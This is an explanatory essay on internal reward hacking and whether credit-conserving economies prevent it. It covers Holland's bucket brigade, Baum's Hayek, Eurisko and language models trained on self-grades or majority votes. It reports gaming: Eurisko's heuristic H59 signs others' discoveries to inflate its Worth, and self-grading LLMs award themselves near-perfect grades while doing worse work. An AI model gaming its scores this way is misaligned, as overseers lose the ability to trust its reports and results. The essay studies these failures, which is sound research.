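# Do Conserved Credit Economies Inside Learning Systems Prevent Internal Reward Hacking?

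## What is internal reward hacking, and what would conserving credit mean?

Internal reward hacking occurs when one part of a learning system gains credit without helping the whole system earn reward. These systems have many small parts, which may be simple rules, short programs or prompted language models. Each part has a credit score that records how much it is worth and determines how much influence it gets. A part that can raise its score without doing useful work therefore gains influence over the system without helping it. Since the 1980s, some researchers have proposed preventing this by having the parts pay one another in credit for useful work and forbidding any payment that creates or destroys credit.

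The idea is old, but people are building such systems again. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets up populations of language-model agents that bid for the right to act, pay whichever agent acted before them, and go bankrupt if they lose too much. All the agents run on the same frozen model and differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B began at 15.9% correct and reached 57.0% in its best run, but the average over runs was 43.9%. The same model working alone, without the agents' short output limits, scores 51.9%, so the market does not reliably beat it. The market does make a group of weak agents much better, entirely by moving credit between them, so it is important that the credit goes to the right agents.

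### The credit assignment problem

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. The reward often comes late. A chess program makes forty moves and then learns that it has won. Some of those moves helped win the game, some made no difference and a few were probably mistakes, but the program can't tell which from the result alone. Working out which early steps deserve credit for a late success is called the credit assignment problem. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes it more generally as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy with many interacting pieces. A company faces it when it uses the year's profit to decide whom to promote and whom to fire.

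*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, gives the example of walking to a station by turning left at the first traffic light and right at the second. At each light, the walker needs to know which of the two it is, so the step that matters may be an act of memory several minutes earlier that had no visible effect at the time. A learner whose only feedback is whether it arrived has to find that step among all the others.

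Language-model agents have made the problem larger. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, with a single reward at the end. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The simplest training methods give every token in the run the same credit. If the run fails because of one bad tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it get the same penalty.

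Many learners also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a future reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 two steps away is worth 81 now.

Zhang defines the credit a step deserves as how much more final reward it brings, on average, than a stated alternative taken in exactly the same situation, with everything afterwards running by the same rules. The answer depends on the alternative, and it can be impossible to recover from records. Suppose an agent takes action 1 whenever a hidden coin falls heads and action 0 whenever it falls tails, and always receives a reward of 1. It could be that action 1 would also have worked on tails, while action 0 would have failed on heads. Or it could be that action 0 always works and action 1 fails on tails. The records are identical in both cases,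 but the credit due to action 1, compared with action 0, is plus one half in the first and minus one half in the second. Saying that part of a learner gained credit "without helping" therefore depends on a comparison the learner may be unable to make.

### Two kinds of reward, two kinds of hacking

Outside reward is what the environment or the trainer gives the whole learner. Credit is the learner's internal record of what each of its parts is worth. Designers want each part's credit to reflect its contribution to outside reward, but nothing guarantees that it will, because the learner computes credit itself.

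Internal reward hacking occurs when part of a learning system earns internal reward without helping the whole system perform better. Suppose a firm shares out a bonus for each contract it wins among everyone whose name is on the last form. A manager who signs that form on every deal collects the bonuses and gets promoted, even though the signature doesn't help the firm win contracts. In outer reward hacking, the whole learner earns outside reward in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose a client pays a call centre for each call closed, and the staff discover that hanging up closes a call. The call centre's income rises and every employee may get a fair share of it, but the callers get no help.

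Internal hacking does lasting damage because credit usually decides more than the next action. Many of these systems use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, discards those that score badly, and breeds new ones by copying, mutating and recombining those that score well. If the score is credit, a part that gains credit without earning it leaves descendants that do the same. In *Economy of Minds*, a language model similarly creates new agents by rewriting the prompts of rich ones.

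### Conservation as a ledger

In ordinary trade, the seller receives what the buyer pays. *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010) treats this as a local conservation law, like those in physics. People can produce goods such as apples, but only a central bank or a government can add to the total amount of money. Agents who could print their own money could buy everything without giving anything in return. Similarly, in a learner that auctions control over the next action, an agent that could create its own credit could outbid every rival and act at any time.

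Write $C_t$ for the sum of all the parts' credit at time $t$, $R_t$ for the outside reward that arrives during the next step, and $T_t$ for the taxes and other declared costs that leave during it. Conservation is then the requirement that

$$C_{t+1} - C_t = R_t - T_t.$$

Payments between parts don't change the total credit, because each one subtracts an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another. *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) states this rule in words for a neural network whose connection weights serve as money. The sum of the weights stays constant, except for what leaks out through the input units and what comes in as payoff.

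The payment rule of Qi and colleagues makes a convenient worked case. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner and collects any outside reward. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays "the house", and its bid leaves the economy. Between runs each agent also pays a fixed rent. With three agents, and invented numbers, one run might go like this:

| Event | A | B | C | Total |
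|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| A wins and pays 10 to the house | 90 | 100 | 100 | 290 |
| B wins and pays 20 to A | 110 | 80 | 100 | 290 |
| C wins, pays 30 to B and collects a reward of 50 | 110 | 110 | 120 | 340 |
| Each agent pays a rent of 1 | 109 | 109 | 119 | 337 |

The total has risen by 37, which is the reward of 50 less the 10 paid to the house and the 3 paid in rent. A and B received none of the outside reward directly, but both made a profit because agents downstream paid for the position they had created. These schemes are attractive as an answer to the credit assignment problem because they can reward such indirect contributions.

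To conserve credit, a system must also account for creating and deleting agents. Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) describes Hayek, a system in which a parent program pays its child's starting wealth out of its own account and gets back whatever is left if the child fails. Both are transfers, so the total stays the same. Hayek also caps each bid at the bidder's wealth. The transfer rule in *Economy of Minds* has no such cap, so an agent can pay with credit it does not have. When the system later deletes that agent for being in debt, the debt disappears, but the agent it paid keeps the money. Deleting an agent with a balance of −4 raises the total by 4 with no outside reward. A new agent's starting wealth also raises the total unless it is charged to an existing account. These sums may be small, but they show that a system can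 balance every trade and still fail to conserve credit. Discounting must be accounted for too. If each payment shrinks by a tenth as it passes back along the chain, the missing tenth must be recorded as a cost.

### How to gain credit without useful work

The simplest way is to create credit. Suppose a faulty rule copies C's payment of 30 into A's account as well as B's. The copy makes A 30 richer without taking credit from anyone else or bringing in extra reward from outside. Kwee and colleagues argue that credit can be created this way in the first of these economies, designed by the computer scientist John Holland, and warn that this can lead to inflation. The ledger equation rules out credit creation by definition.

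In credit diversion, a part receives credit that other parts earned, while the total stays the same. Suppose a fourth agent, D, does nothing except be active at the moment of payment, and the system splits the reward of 50 equally among active agents. D collects 25. C still pays B 30 but now receives only 25, so it loses 5 a run instead of gaining 20. After also paying the rent of 1, C goes bankrupt in the seventeenth run, even though its action brought in the reward, and D survives. The ledger balances throughout. C might survive by lowering its bid, but then B would bear the loss, and after B perhaps A. Baum and Durdanovic describe this as a tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a resource that nobody owns. They point out that under shared reward an agent can profit from being active at the right time even if its action harms the system.

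The remaining way is to collect reward from outside for the wrong thing, which is outer reward hacking. Suppose the trainer's test gives a reward of 50 for an answer that merely looks correct, and C is good at producing such answers. The figures in the table above stay the same, because C still collects the reward and A and B still get their shares for setting it up. Conservation passes a badly chosen reward back along the chain in the same way as a good one, so parts that specialise in earning it will accumulate credit through legitimate trades, and the internal accounts will still balance.

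Conservation by definition forbids only the creation of credit. How much it helps therefore depends on how much internal reward hacking consists of creating credit or needs new credit to continue. Conservation may also limit diversion, because when the total is fixed, diverted credit has to come out of another part's account, and that part might be able to block the transfer.

### The claim and its authors

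Proposals for conserving credit differ. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace this line of work from Holland to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added credit conservation, and then to Eric Baum, who added strictly enforced property rights. These rules fix which part of the system owns the right to act and to be paid, and they make every transfer voluntary.

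Schmidhuber's credit-conserving designs date from a 1987 thesis and the 1989 neural network paper. Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber himself, call the 1987 designs the first to enforce conservation of total credit. They also concede that one of those designs let agents steal money from each other and use it for a while in ways that didn't help the system, so credit was diverted even though the economy was built to conserve it.

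Baum's claim is more ambitious. As Baum and Durdanovic put it, if everything has an owner, all trade is voluntary, trade conserves money, and agents make only profitable deals, then a new agent can earn money only by raising what the world pays to the system as a whole. A line of algebra shows which condition does which job. Leave taxes aside. Let $R$ and $G$ be the outside reward and the combined gain of the existing agents before a newcomer arrives, and $R'$ and $G'$ the same quantities afterwards. Conservation means that $G = R$ before, and that the newcomer's gain $g$ plus $G'$ equals $R'$ after. Therefore

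$$g = (R' - R) + (G - G').$$

The newcomer's gain is the extra reward it brings in plus whatever the others lose. Conservation guarantees only this identity. Ownership and voluntary trade have to keep the others from losing on net, on the reasoning that no sensible agent agrees to a deal that leaves it worse off. Baum and Durdanovic accept that some agents will not be sensible. They argue that such agents get exploited and go broke, so in the limit only agents that help extract money from the world survive. Until the foolish agents go broke, other agents profit by exploiting them.

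Even when no agent makes a bad trade, an agent can still profit without adding anything. Let E be an exact copy of B that bids 21 where B bids 20. E wins the auction, pays A 21, sells to C for 30 and makes 9. The outside reward is still 50, but B has lost its profit of 10 because it cannot refuse to be outbid. Competition can prevent this. If rivals keep bidding until the price reaches 30, a copy earns nothing. Baum had already tied the claim to prices in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, reporting that market prices come to estimate future reward and that new agents can enter only if they have greater expected utility than their direct competitors. The protection therefore depends on how good the prices are. In *Economy of Minds*, each agent's bid is fixed at entry, just above the highest competing bid, so B can never raise its bid in response to E, and the price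 rises only when another agent enters.

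## What happens when a learner can award credit to itself?

In the trades described so far, one agent's income usually comes from another agent's account. Eurisko, a discovery program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983), had no such rule. It kept scores for its own parts, and the parts could change the scores. Language models that grade their own answers during training have much the same control over their scores. Both Eurisko and such models have ended up with nearly perfect scores for useless work.

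### Eurisko's heuristics and their Worth

Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as elementary mathematics, chip design and war games, and for new heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what to try next, with conditions and actions. *TRACE.MAR[AM,DBL]* (1981), a run trace from Lenat's archived files that apparently comes from Eurisko, includes a heuristic called H1. When something has a few good instances and many poor ones, H1 conjectures that more specialised versions would be more useful.

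Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so one heuristic could edit another. In one run, a heuristic proposed generalising H12, which had already succeeded many times. Another heuristic replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed its preliminary relevance test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics against such changes.

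Each concept in Eurisko had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1000. For a ship's weapon, Worth measured how useful the weapon was in battle, and a separate score, MyWorth, measured how useful the weapon's entry had been to Eurisko's own research. The energy gun started at 500 on both, and both scores later fell for good reasons. Its Worth fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Its MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

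Eurisko chose a topic, then a task, then heuristics to apply to the task, and other things being equal it preferred heuristics with higher Worth. Worth also influenced what the program modified. In another trace from the same month, *T329.8[AM,DBL]* (1981), it picks a piece of H1 to specialise because that piece has high Worth. A heuristic with a high score was therefore likely to be used more and probably to have more descendants.

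With a lot of human help, Eurisko won the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding those he liked, and he gives himself 60% of the credit for the win. Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game's designers hadn't intended this, and from their side it looks like outer reward hacking. But the ships really survived longer, so the parts of Eurisko that found the trick had earned their credit.

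### The heuristic that signed other heuristics' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they couldn't see why it was so good. They monitored it and found that whenever a conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat gives no formula for how a discovery raised its discoverers' Worth. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, an account of finding the lost code in public archives, says the published papers carefully avoided such details. The traces offer a little evidence. In *TRACE.MAR[AM,DBL]*, a task has a list labelled "CreditTo", which names H5 and H1. H1's code also sets the starting Worth of each conjecture it makes. If H59 worked on lists like this one, it only had to edit data that the program used without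 checking.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small "meta-level" of code where they couldn't access it. He doesn't report whether any later heuristic got around this protection. Another heuristic had shown how much damage open access could do by classifying all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marking them for elimination. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when Eurisko happened to delete it among the first.

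### Would a fixed total of Worth have stopped it?

Eurisko did not conserve credit. It capped each concept's Worth at 1000 but did not limit the total. The energy gun's first 500 points were not taken from any other concept, and a discovery could raise one score without lowering another.

The effect conservation would have had depends on how the program awarded credit to discoverers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten heuristics each make one discovery worth 60 points, and H59 adds its name to all ten. The two rules for awarding credit are the obvious candidates.

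| Payment rule | Each real discoverer | H59 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| H59 absent | 60 | 0 | 600 |
| Every name gets the full 60 | 60 | 600 | 1,200 |
| The names share 60 equally | 30 | 300 | 600 |

If every name gets the full amount, H59 creates 600 points of new credit. A fixed total would prevent this by splitting the credit among the names. H59 would then receive half as much, but it would still have ten times the Worth of any real discoverer. Eurisko used Worth to compare heuristics, so H59 would still have ranked first. H59 would have been diverting credit instead of creating it, with almost no change in which heuristics had influence.

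The one difference sharing makes is that the real discoverers now lose 30 points each. An economy that gave them ownership of their discoveries and a veto over any new signature could have let them keep H59 out, but Eurisko's heuristics had neither. Ownership also needs a reliable record of which heuristic did the work, a difficulty shared by any scheme that rewards the creators of successful agents.

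A conservation rule would itself have been code, so unless Lenat had put it in the protected part, a heuristic could have edited it as easily as H59 edited the list of names. Conservation would therefore have worked only with Lenat's remedy, which could have been enough on its own if it protected the record of discoverers.

### Language models that grade their own answers

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models a much more direct way to award themselves credit. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task the reward is for. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and ignored food.

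They begin with a short proof. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most $r$ per step on average, with $r$ below 1, and an action that always earns 1 is available at every step. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Always taking the manipulative action is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing one step of honest work and then behaving in the best possible way is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

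$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0.$$

However patient the learner is, it does best by manipulating its reward. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, which include a perfect cheat that is always available. A model whose reward is its own grade meets these assumptions because it can always give itself a 1.

The experiment trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, was used to score the summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples, under one of three conditions. In Control, the model did not grade itself and received its true score as reward. In Honest, it graded itself, but the reward was still the true score. In Selfgrade, its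 own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so a difference between their results should come from whether the grade determined the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. So in Selfgrade, Llama had largely stopped doing the work as well as exaggerating its quality. The average grade exceeded the average true score by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and by about 0.55 in Honest, which suggests that the link between grade and reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the measure, ROUGE. Even training on ROUGE got Llama only to about 0.20, so a model that gives a decent summary 0.7 will look badly overconfident.

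The gap was much smaller where the right answer was clear, at about 0.20 for film reviews in Selfgrade. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting point out that these are small models with a very simple way to cheat. They also warn that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

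Exploiting a grade that a model gives its own answer is internal reward hacking. The model produces the grade, and no outside signal shows whether the answer was good, so the grade is internal credit that the trainer treats as external reward. It resembles outer reward hacking because the trainer's software gives the grade to the whole model, as it would any other reward.

### Training on votes and confidence

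Few people would deliberately train a model on a reward it can set directly, but a less obvious form of self-grading has become popular because it needs no answer key. The model answers each problem many times, the trainer treats the most common answer as correct, and every attempt that matches it gets a reward of 1.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority vote of its own attempts works surprisingly well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem. Accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of the three training sets the method matched training with real answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward from voting jumped.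 The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question, which maximizes the reward because all the attempts agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a case in which a model trained on votes reasons correctly through a problem and then gives 0 as its final answer.

On a single problem, training a model on its own majority vote can't correct a wrong majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's favourite answer to 1, whether it is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive the speed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer, right or wrong, by a constant, $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the training resists change.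 With a constant of 3, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward for confidence. The model's answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured.

He and colleagues also compared voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words. All five raised accuracy and then lowered it, and tuning the settings mostly changed when accuracy began to fall. With the most stable settings they could find, this happened after about 1,000 steps. The models exploited each reward differently. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words, which favours short texts, and answers got shorter. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the text, and the model filled its answers with repeated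 phrases, which are easy to predict.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewarding a model for its confidence led to collapse in every setting they tried. Voting helped only models that already had extra training on mathematics, but a Llama model that had failed under voting improved when they first trained it on worked solutions. Voting can reward good work when the model is already usually right, which is also when voting is least needed.

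### Why more problems make collapse more likely

The single-problem arithmetic can't explain how the number of training problems affects reward hacking. He and colleagues kept the number of training steps at 600 and varied the number of problems. Training was stable with 128 or fewer problems, while 512 or more always led to reward hacking. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong.

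Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to one part of the learner collecting credit from all the problems at once. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the preference for one of them on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$. The parameter $v$ pushes every problem towards the same answer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ gets a contribution from every problem. At first the contributions to $v$ roughly cancel, because different problems favour different answers. If chance tips the balance, problems that are still undecided amplify the push. Training also makes each problem more decided, which eventually stops the amplification, but this takes longer when there are more problems. Collapse becomes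 likely above about

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

problems. Here $\delta$ is the size of the chance imbalance, $a$ is the model's initial confidence, $F(a)$ is how fast a problem with that confidence becomes more decided, and $F^*$ is the greatest value $F$ can take. In one set of simulations the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to chance.

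The parameter $v$ fits the definition of internal reward hacking closely. It gains influence from agreement on every problem but contributes nothing to solving any of them, much as H59 gained from every discovery. Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network that compared sums of digits. The network never collapsed when it was built so that no parameter could push all the answers the same way. When Ding added such a parameter back with enough strength, almost every run collapsed. The theory predicted individual outcomes less accurately, and predictions based on measurements taken before training were correct in 71% of cases.

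To block the shared push, Ding gave the ordinary network a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

### Credit with no one to pay for it

A conservation rule would limit the total credit a self-grading model could award, but it would not stop the model from rewarding bad summaries. The model receives no outside reward, so conservation would keep its total credit constant. If it had 20 points to distribute over 100 summaries, it could not give every summary a 1, but it could give a 1 to the twenty worst. In the earlier three-agent economy, C pays B 30 only because B's work lets C collect 50 from outside. If B's work were useless, C would lose credit by buying it. No part of a self-grading model buys the summary or loses anything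 when the grade is too high.

Training on votes comes close to a real test, because common versions of it already conserve credit in one sense. If two of three attempts agree, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with an average of two thirds. Many algorithms subtract this average before updating the model, which leaves one third, one third and minus two thirds. These sum to zero, so the majority gains exactly what the minority loses. Ding shows that with three attempts, subtracting the average multiplies the typical push on the model by two thirds and does not change its direction. A popular algorithm that also rescales the result collapsed at the same number of problems as one that subtracts nothing. Shafayat and colleagues used a method that subtracts the average of the other attempts, which also makes the sum zero, and it collapsed too.

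The collapses show that making gains and losses cancel is not enough when the learner decides which attempts gain. They don't rule out that a full economy with owners and prices could work, because no part of the model holds these adjusted rewards in an account or can refuse a trade that lowers an attempt's reward.

The remedies that helped took at least some control over credit away from the learner. Shafayat and colleagues collected the votes once, from the original model, and kept them fixed during training. Many of those votes must have been wrong, but training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with live votes did at its peak. Stopping early also worked, and they used real answers to 1% of the problems to find the peak.

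Self-grading can also succeed when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles that ask for a sum reaching a target number, and had each model check its own solutions. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, and then recovered, while the number of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. The smaller untuned model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%.

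## How does the bucket brigade pass credit, and does it conserve it?

John Holland designed the bucket brigade to pass credit between the rules of a classifier system. A classifier system is a learner made of many condition-action rules, called classifiers, and a genetic algorithm that breeds new ones. Each rule holds a store of credit called its strength. Every rule gives up part of its strength when it acts, unlike the parts of a model that grades its own answers. That strength goes to the rules that acted just before it, so reward moves back along a chain of rules, much as people in a line pass buckets of water to a fire.

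In most versions of the bucket brigade, a trade between two rules conserves credit. Conservation fails mostly when the program adds, deletes or taxes rules, and the versions differ a good deal in how they do this.

### One cycle of a classifier system

Holland and Burks's patent *Method of controlling a classifier system* describes a program that runs in cycles and uses a shared list of messages, each a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s. At the start of a cycle, some messages describe the outside world, and the others come from rules that won in the previous cycle.

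The program compares every message with every rule. A rule's condition is a string of 0s, 1s and #s, where # matches either digit, so the condition 1##0 matches 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. If messages match all of a rule's conditions, the rule can bid to post its own message. Its bid is a constant multiplied by the rule's strength, "bid-ratio" and support. The bid-ratio normally rises with the rule's specificity, the number of 0s and 1s in its conditions. A rule with the condition 1100 therefore outbids an equally strong rule with the condition 1##0, which lets exceptions override general rules. Support measures how much the senders of the matched messages bid to post them, compared with the average for all bidders.

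The auction is partly random, so weaker rules sometimes win. The winners' messages replace the old list, and some drive outputs such as a robot's motors. The program transfers each winner's bid to the rules whose messages the winner used. If the learner has reached its goal, the program also rewards the rules that won in that cycle. Finally, it can tax every rule a little, with further taxes for bidding and for winning, so that rules that never earn anything gradually lose their credit.

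Leaving support out, the strength of a winning rule $i$ changes by

$$S_i(t+1) = S_i(t) - B_i(t) - T_i(t) + P_i(t) + R_i(t), \qquad B_i(t) = c\,\sigma_i\,S_i(t).$$

Here $B_i$ is the rule's bid, $c$ is a small constant, $\sigma_i$ is the rule's specificity, $T_i$ is tax and $R_i$ is the outside reward the rule receives. $P_i$ is what other rules pay for its messages. That income arrives a cycle after the rule acts, because no other rule can use a message until it is on the list.

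### A chain of three rules

Suppose three rules, A, B and C, always act in that order, and C's action earns a reward of 20. Each rule starts with a strength of 50 and bids a tenth of its strength. There are no taxes.

| Episodes completed | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 165 |
| 2 | 50 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 180 |
| 3 | 50.15 | 54.2 | 90.65 | 195 |
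| 10 | 60.5 | 89.6 | 147.7 | 297.8 |
| 50 | 183 | 195 | 199 | 577 |
| Eventually | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

In the first episode, each rule pays 5. A and B each get 5 back from the next rule in the chain, and C gets 20 from outside. No rule acted before A, so A's 5 leaves the system and the total rises by 15. In the second episode, C bids 6.5, a tenth of its 65, which gives B its first profit. A makes its first profit, 0.15, in the third episode.

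The strengths stop changing when every rule's bid is 20. At that point C passes the whole reward to B, B passes the same amount to A, and A's bid takes it out of the system. Grefenstette (1988) proves more generally in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that when a chain has settled, every rule's bid must equal its income, so rules that bid the same fraction of their strength all have the same strength.

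Earlier rules take much longer to approach 200. C covers half the distance from 50 to 200 in 7 episodes, B in 17 and A in 27. Each further step back adds about ten episodes, because a rule passes on only a tenth of its strength each time. In a chain of eight, the first rule would gain nothing until the eighth episode and would need about 77 episodes to get halfway. A larger bid fraction would speed this up, but the strengths would depend more on the last few rewards, which may have been lucky.

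The delay also affects breeding. After ten episodes, C has about 2.4 times the strength of A, although the reward depends on both. A genetic algorithm that chooses parents in proportion to strength would pick C about 2.4 times as often as A, and it might delete A before A's share arrived. Holland and Burks suggest having the program look for groups of rules that act in sequence and build new rules that carry reward back to the early rules faster.

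### Grefenstette's comparison with profit sharing

The slow route back is avoidable if the program remembers which rules acted. In the profit-sharing plan, which Grefenstette adapted from an earlier classifier system, the program waits for the reward $r$ and then updates every rule that acted during the episode:

$$S_i \leftarrow S_i - bS_i + br.$$

With $b = 0.1$ and a reward of 200, each rule receives 20. A, B and C would all gain strength as fast as C does in the table.

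Grefenstette first compared the two methods on a small problem with seven fixed rules and no genetic algorithm. Each episode started at one of two positions and took three steps. From the first position, the rules led to a reward of 1,000. From the second, the program had to choose between rule R5, which led to a reward of 300, and rule R4, which led to nothing. Rule R6 made the problem difficult because it could act in two positions. It collected the 1,000 on the path from the first position and 0 after R4.

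After 1,000 episodes of the bucket brigade, R4 had a strength of 644 and R5 had 300. At those strengths, R4 would have won about two in three auctions, even though choosing it meant losing a reward of 300. Under profit sharing, R4's strength fell to 4. The average reward was 526 with the bucket brigade and 628 with profit sharing. Perfect play would have earned 650.

R4 got its strength by selling to R6, which could pay because it earned 1,000 elsewhere. Every payment balanced, but R4 gained credit while making the whole learner earn less. This is internal reward hacking, in the form of credit diversion. R6's strength is a single number, so R6 pays the same for a useless position as for a valuable one. Grefenstette describes the underlying problem as a decoupling: strength in the bucket brigade predicts the next internal payment, which can diverge from outside reward.

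Profit sharing conserves credit much less strictly than the bucket brigade. Three rules that share in a reward of 200 receive 60 in total, whereas the bucket brigade would add only 20 to the system. If more than ten rules acted, they would receive more than the reward. Each rule also gives up a bid, but no other rule receives it. A rule that joins a successful run therefore gains credit without any other rule losing it. Although profit sharing conserves less, it did better in this comparison because it compares each rule directly with the reward the environment gave at the end.

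The second test was harder and included a genetic algorithm. The program had to make eight decisions to cross a grid of 288 states, with final rewards from 0 to 1,000, and could keep at most 128 rules. Profit sharing averaged a reward of 632 over five runs, compared with 468 for the bucket brigade and 250 for random moves. Grefenstette warns that the result isn't conclusive, because it depends on settings that nobody had tuned carefully. But other researchers had already found that the bucket brigade performed poorly on chains of about this length unless specially designed "bridge" rules linked the early and late steps.

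Profit sharing also has drawbacks. The designer must decide where an episode ends, and a rule gets no credit for rewards that arrive after that. The program must also record which rules acted, and the method may not suit systems in which many rules act at once. Grefenstette's best system, RUDI, used both methods. It chose actions by profit sharing and used bucket-brigade strengths only to find rules that tend to act in the same chain, so that breeding would keep them together. RUDI evolved whole sets of rules instead of single ones and reached 943 out of a possible 1,000. A similar system without the bucket-brigade grouping reached 791. There, the bucket brigade helped by showing which rules work together, which doesn't require a rule's strength to measure its worth.

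Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, also questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate. They got better results on simple mazes by combining it with backwards averaging and by joining rules into larger units, though their experiments were limited.

### Where credit enters and leaves

The three-rule chain conserves credit if A's bid counts as a declared cost. That cost also keeps the strengths finite. If A paid nothing to act, it would gain 20 in every episode and its strength would grow without limit. All of that growth would come from outside reward, so a rule's strength can grow without limit even in an economy that conserves credit perfectly.

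Taxes are also declared costs, but they change which rules end up with the credit. Suppose each rule in the chain loses 1% of its strength to tax whenever it acts. C then settles at about 182, B at 165 and A at 150. The reward of 20 still equals the credit leaving the chain, with about 15 leaving through A's bid and 5 through tax. In a chain of eight, the first rule would settle at about 93, roughly half the strength of the last. A tax meant for idle rules can therefore weaken the early steps of a useful chain.

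New rules need some strength to bid with, and this starting strength is the most common source of unearned credit. Suppose a new rule starts with 50, keeps buying positions from a useless rule, bids a tenth of its strength each time and earns nothing. After 22 purchases it has handed over about 45. When it fails, the program replaces it with another new rule that also starts with 50. The useless rule can survive on these starting grants without ever contributing to a reward.

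Holland and Burks close this gap with a treasury. It collects taxes and the remaining strength of deleted rules, and it supplies rewards and the starting strength of new rules, so the total held by the rules and the treasury stays constant. But the useless rule in the example would do just as well, because its customers' starting strength would now be diverted from the other rules through taxes instead of being created. New customers would stop coming only if whoever created them had to bear the loss, or if the treasury ran out.

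When a rule uses messages from two others, paying its full bid to both would create credit. In Kwee and colleagues' account of Holland's scheme, the program divides the bid among the senders, which conserves credit. Holland and Burks reward every rule that won in the successful cycle, so unless the program fixes the total reward in advance, a cycle with ten winners receives more than a cycle with two.

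Some versions also discount payments, so credit is lost at every step. If each payment in the three-rule chain shrinks to 71% of the bid, C still settles at 200, but B settles at 142 and A at about 101. Of the 20 that comes in each time, nearly 10 is lost between the rules and the rest leaves with A's bid. In a chain of eight rules, the first would settle at only 18, so early rules have much less to bid.

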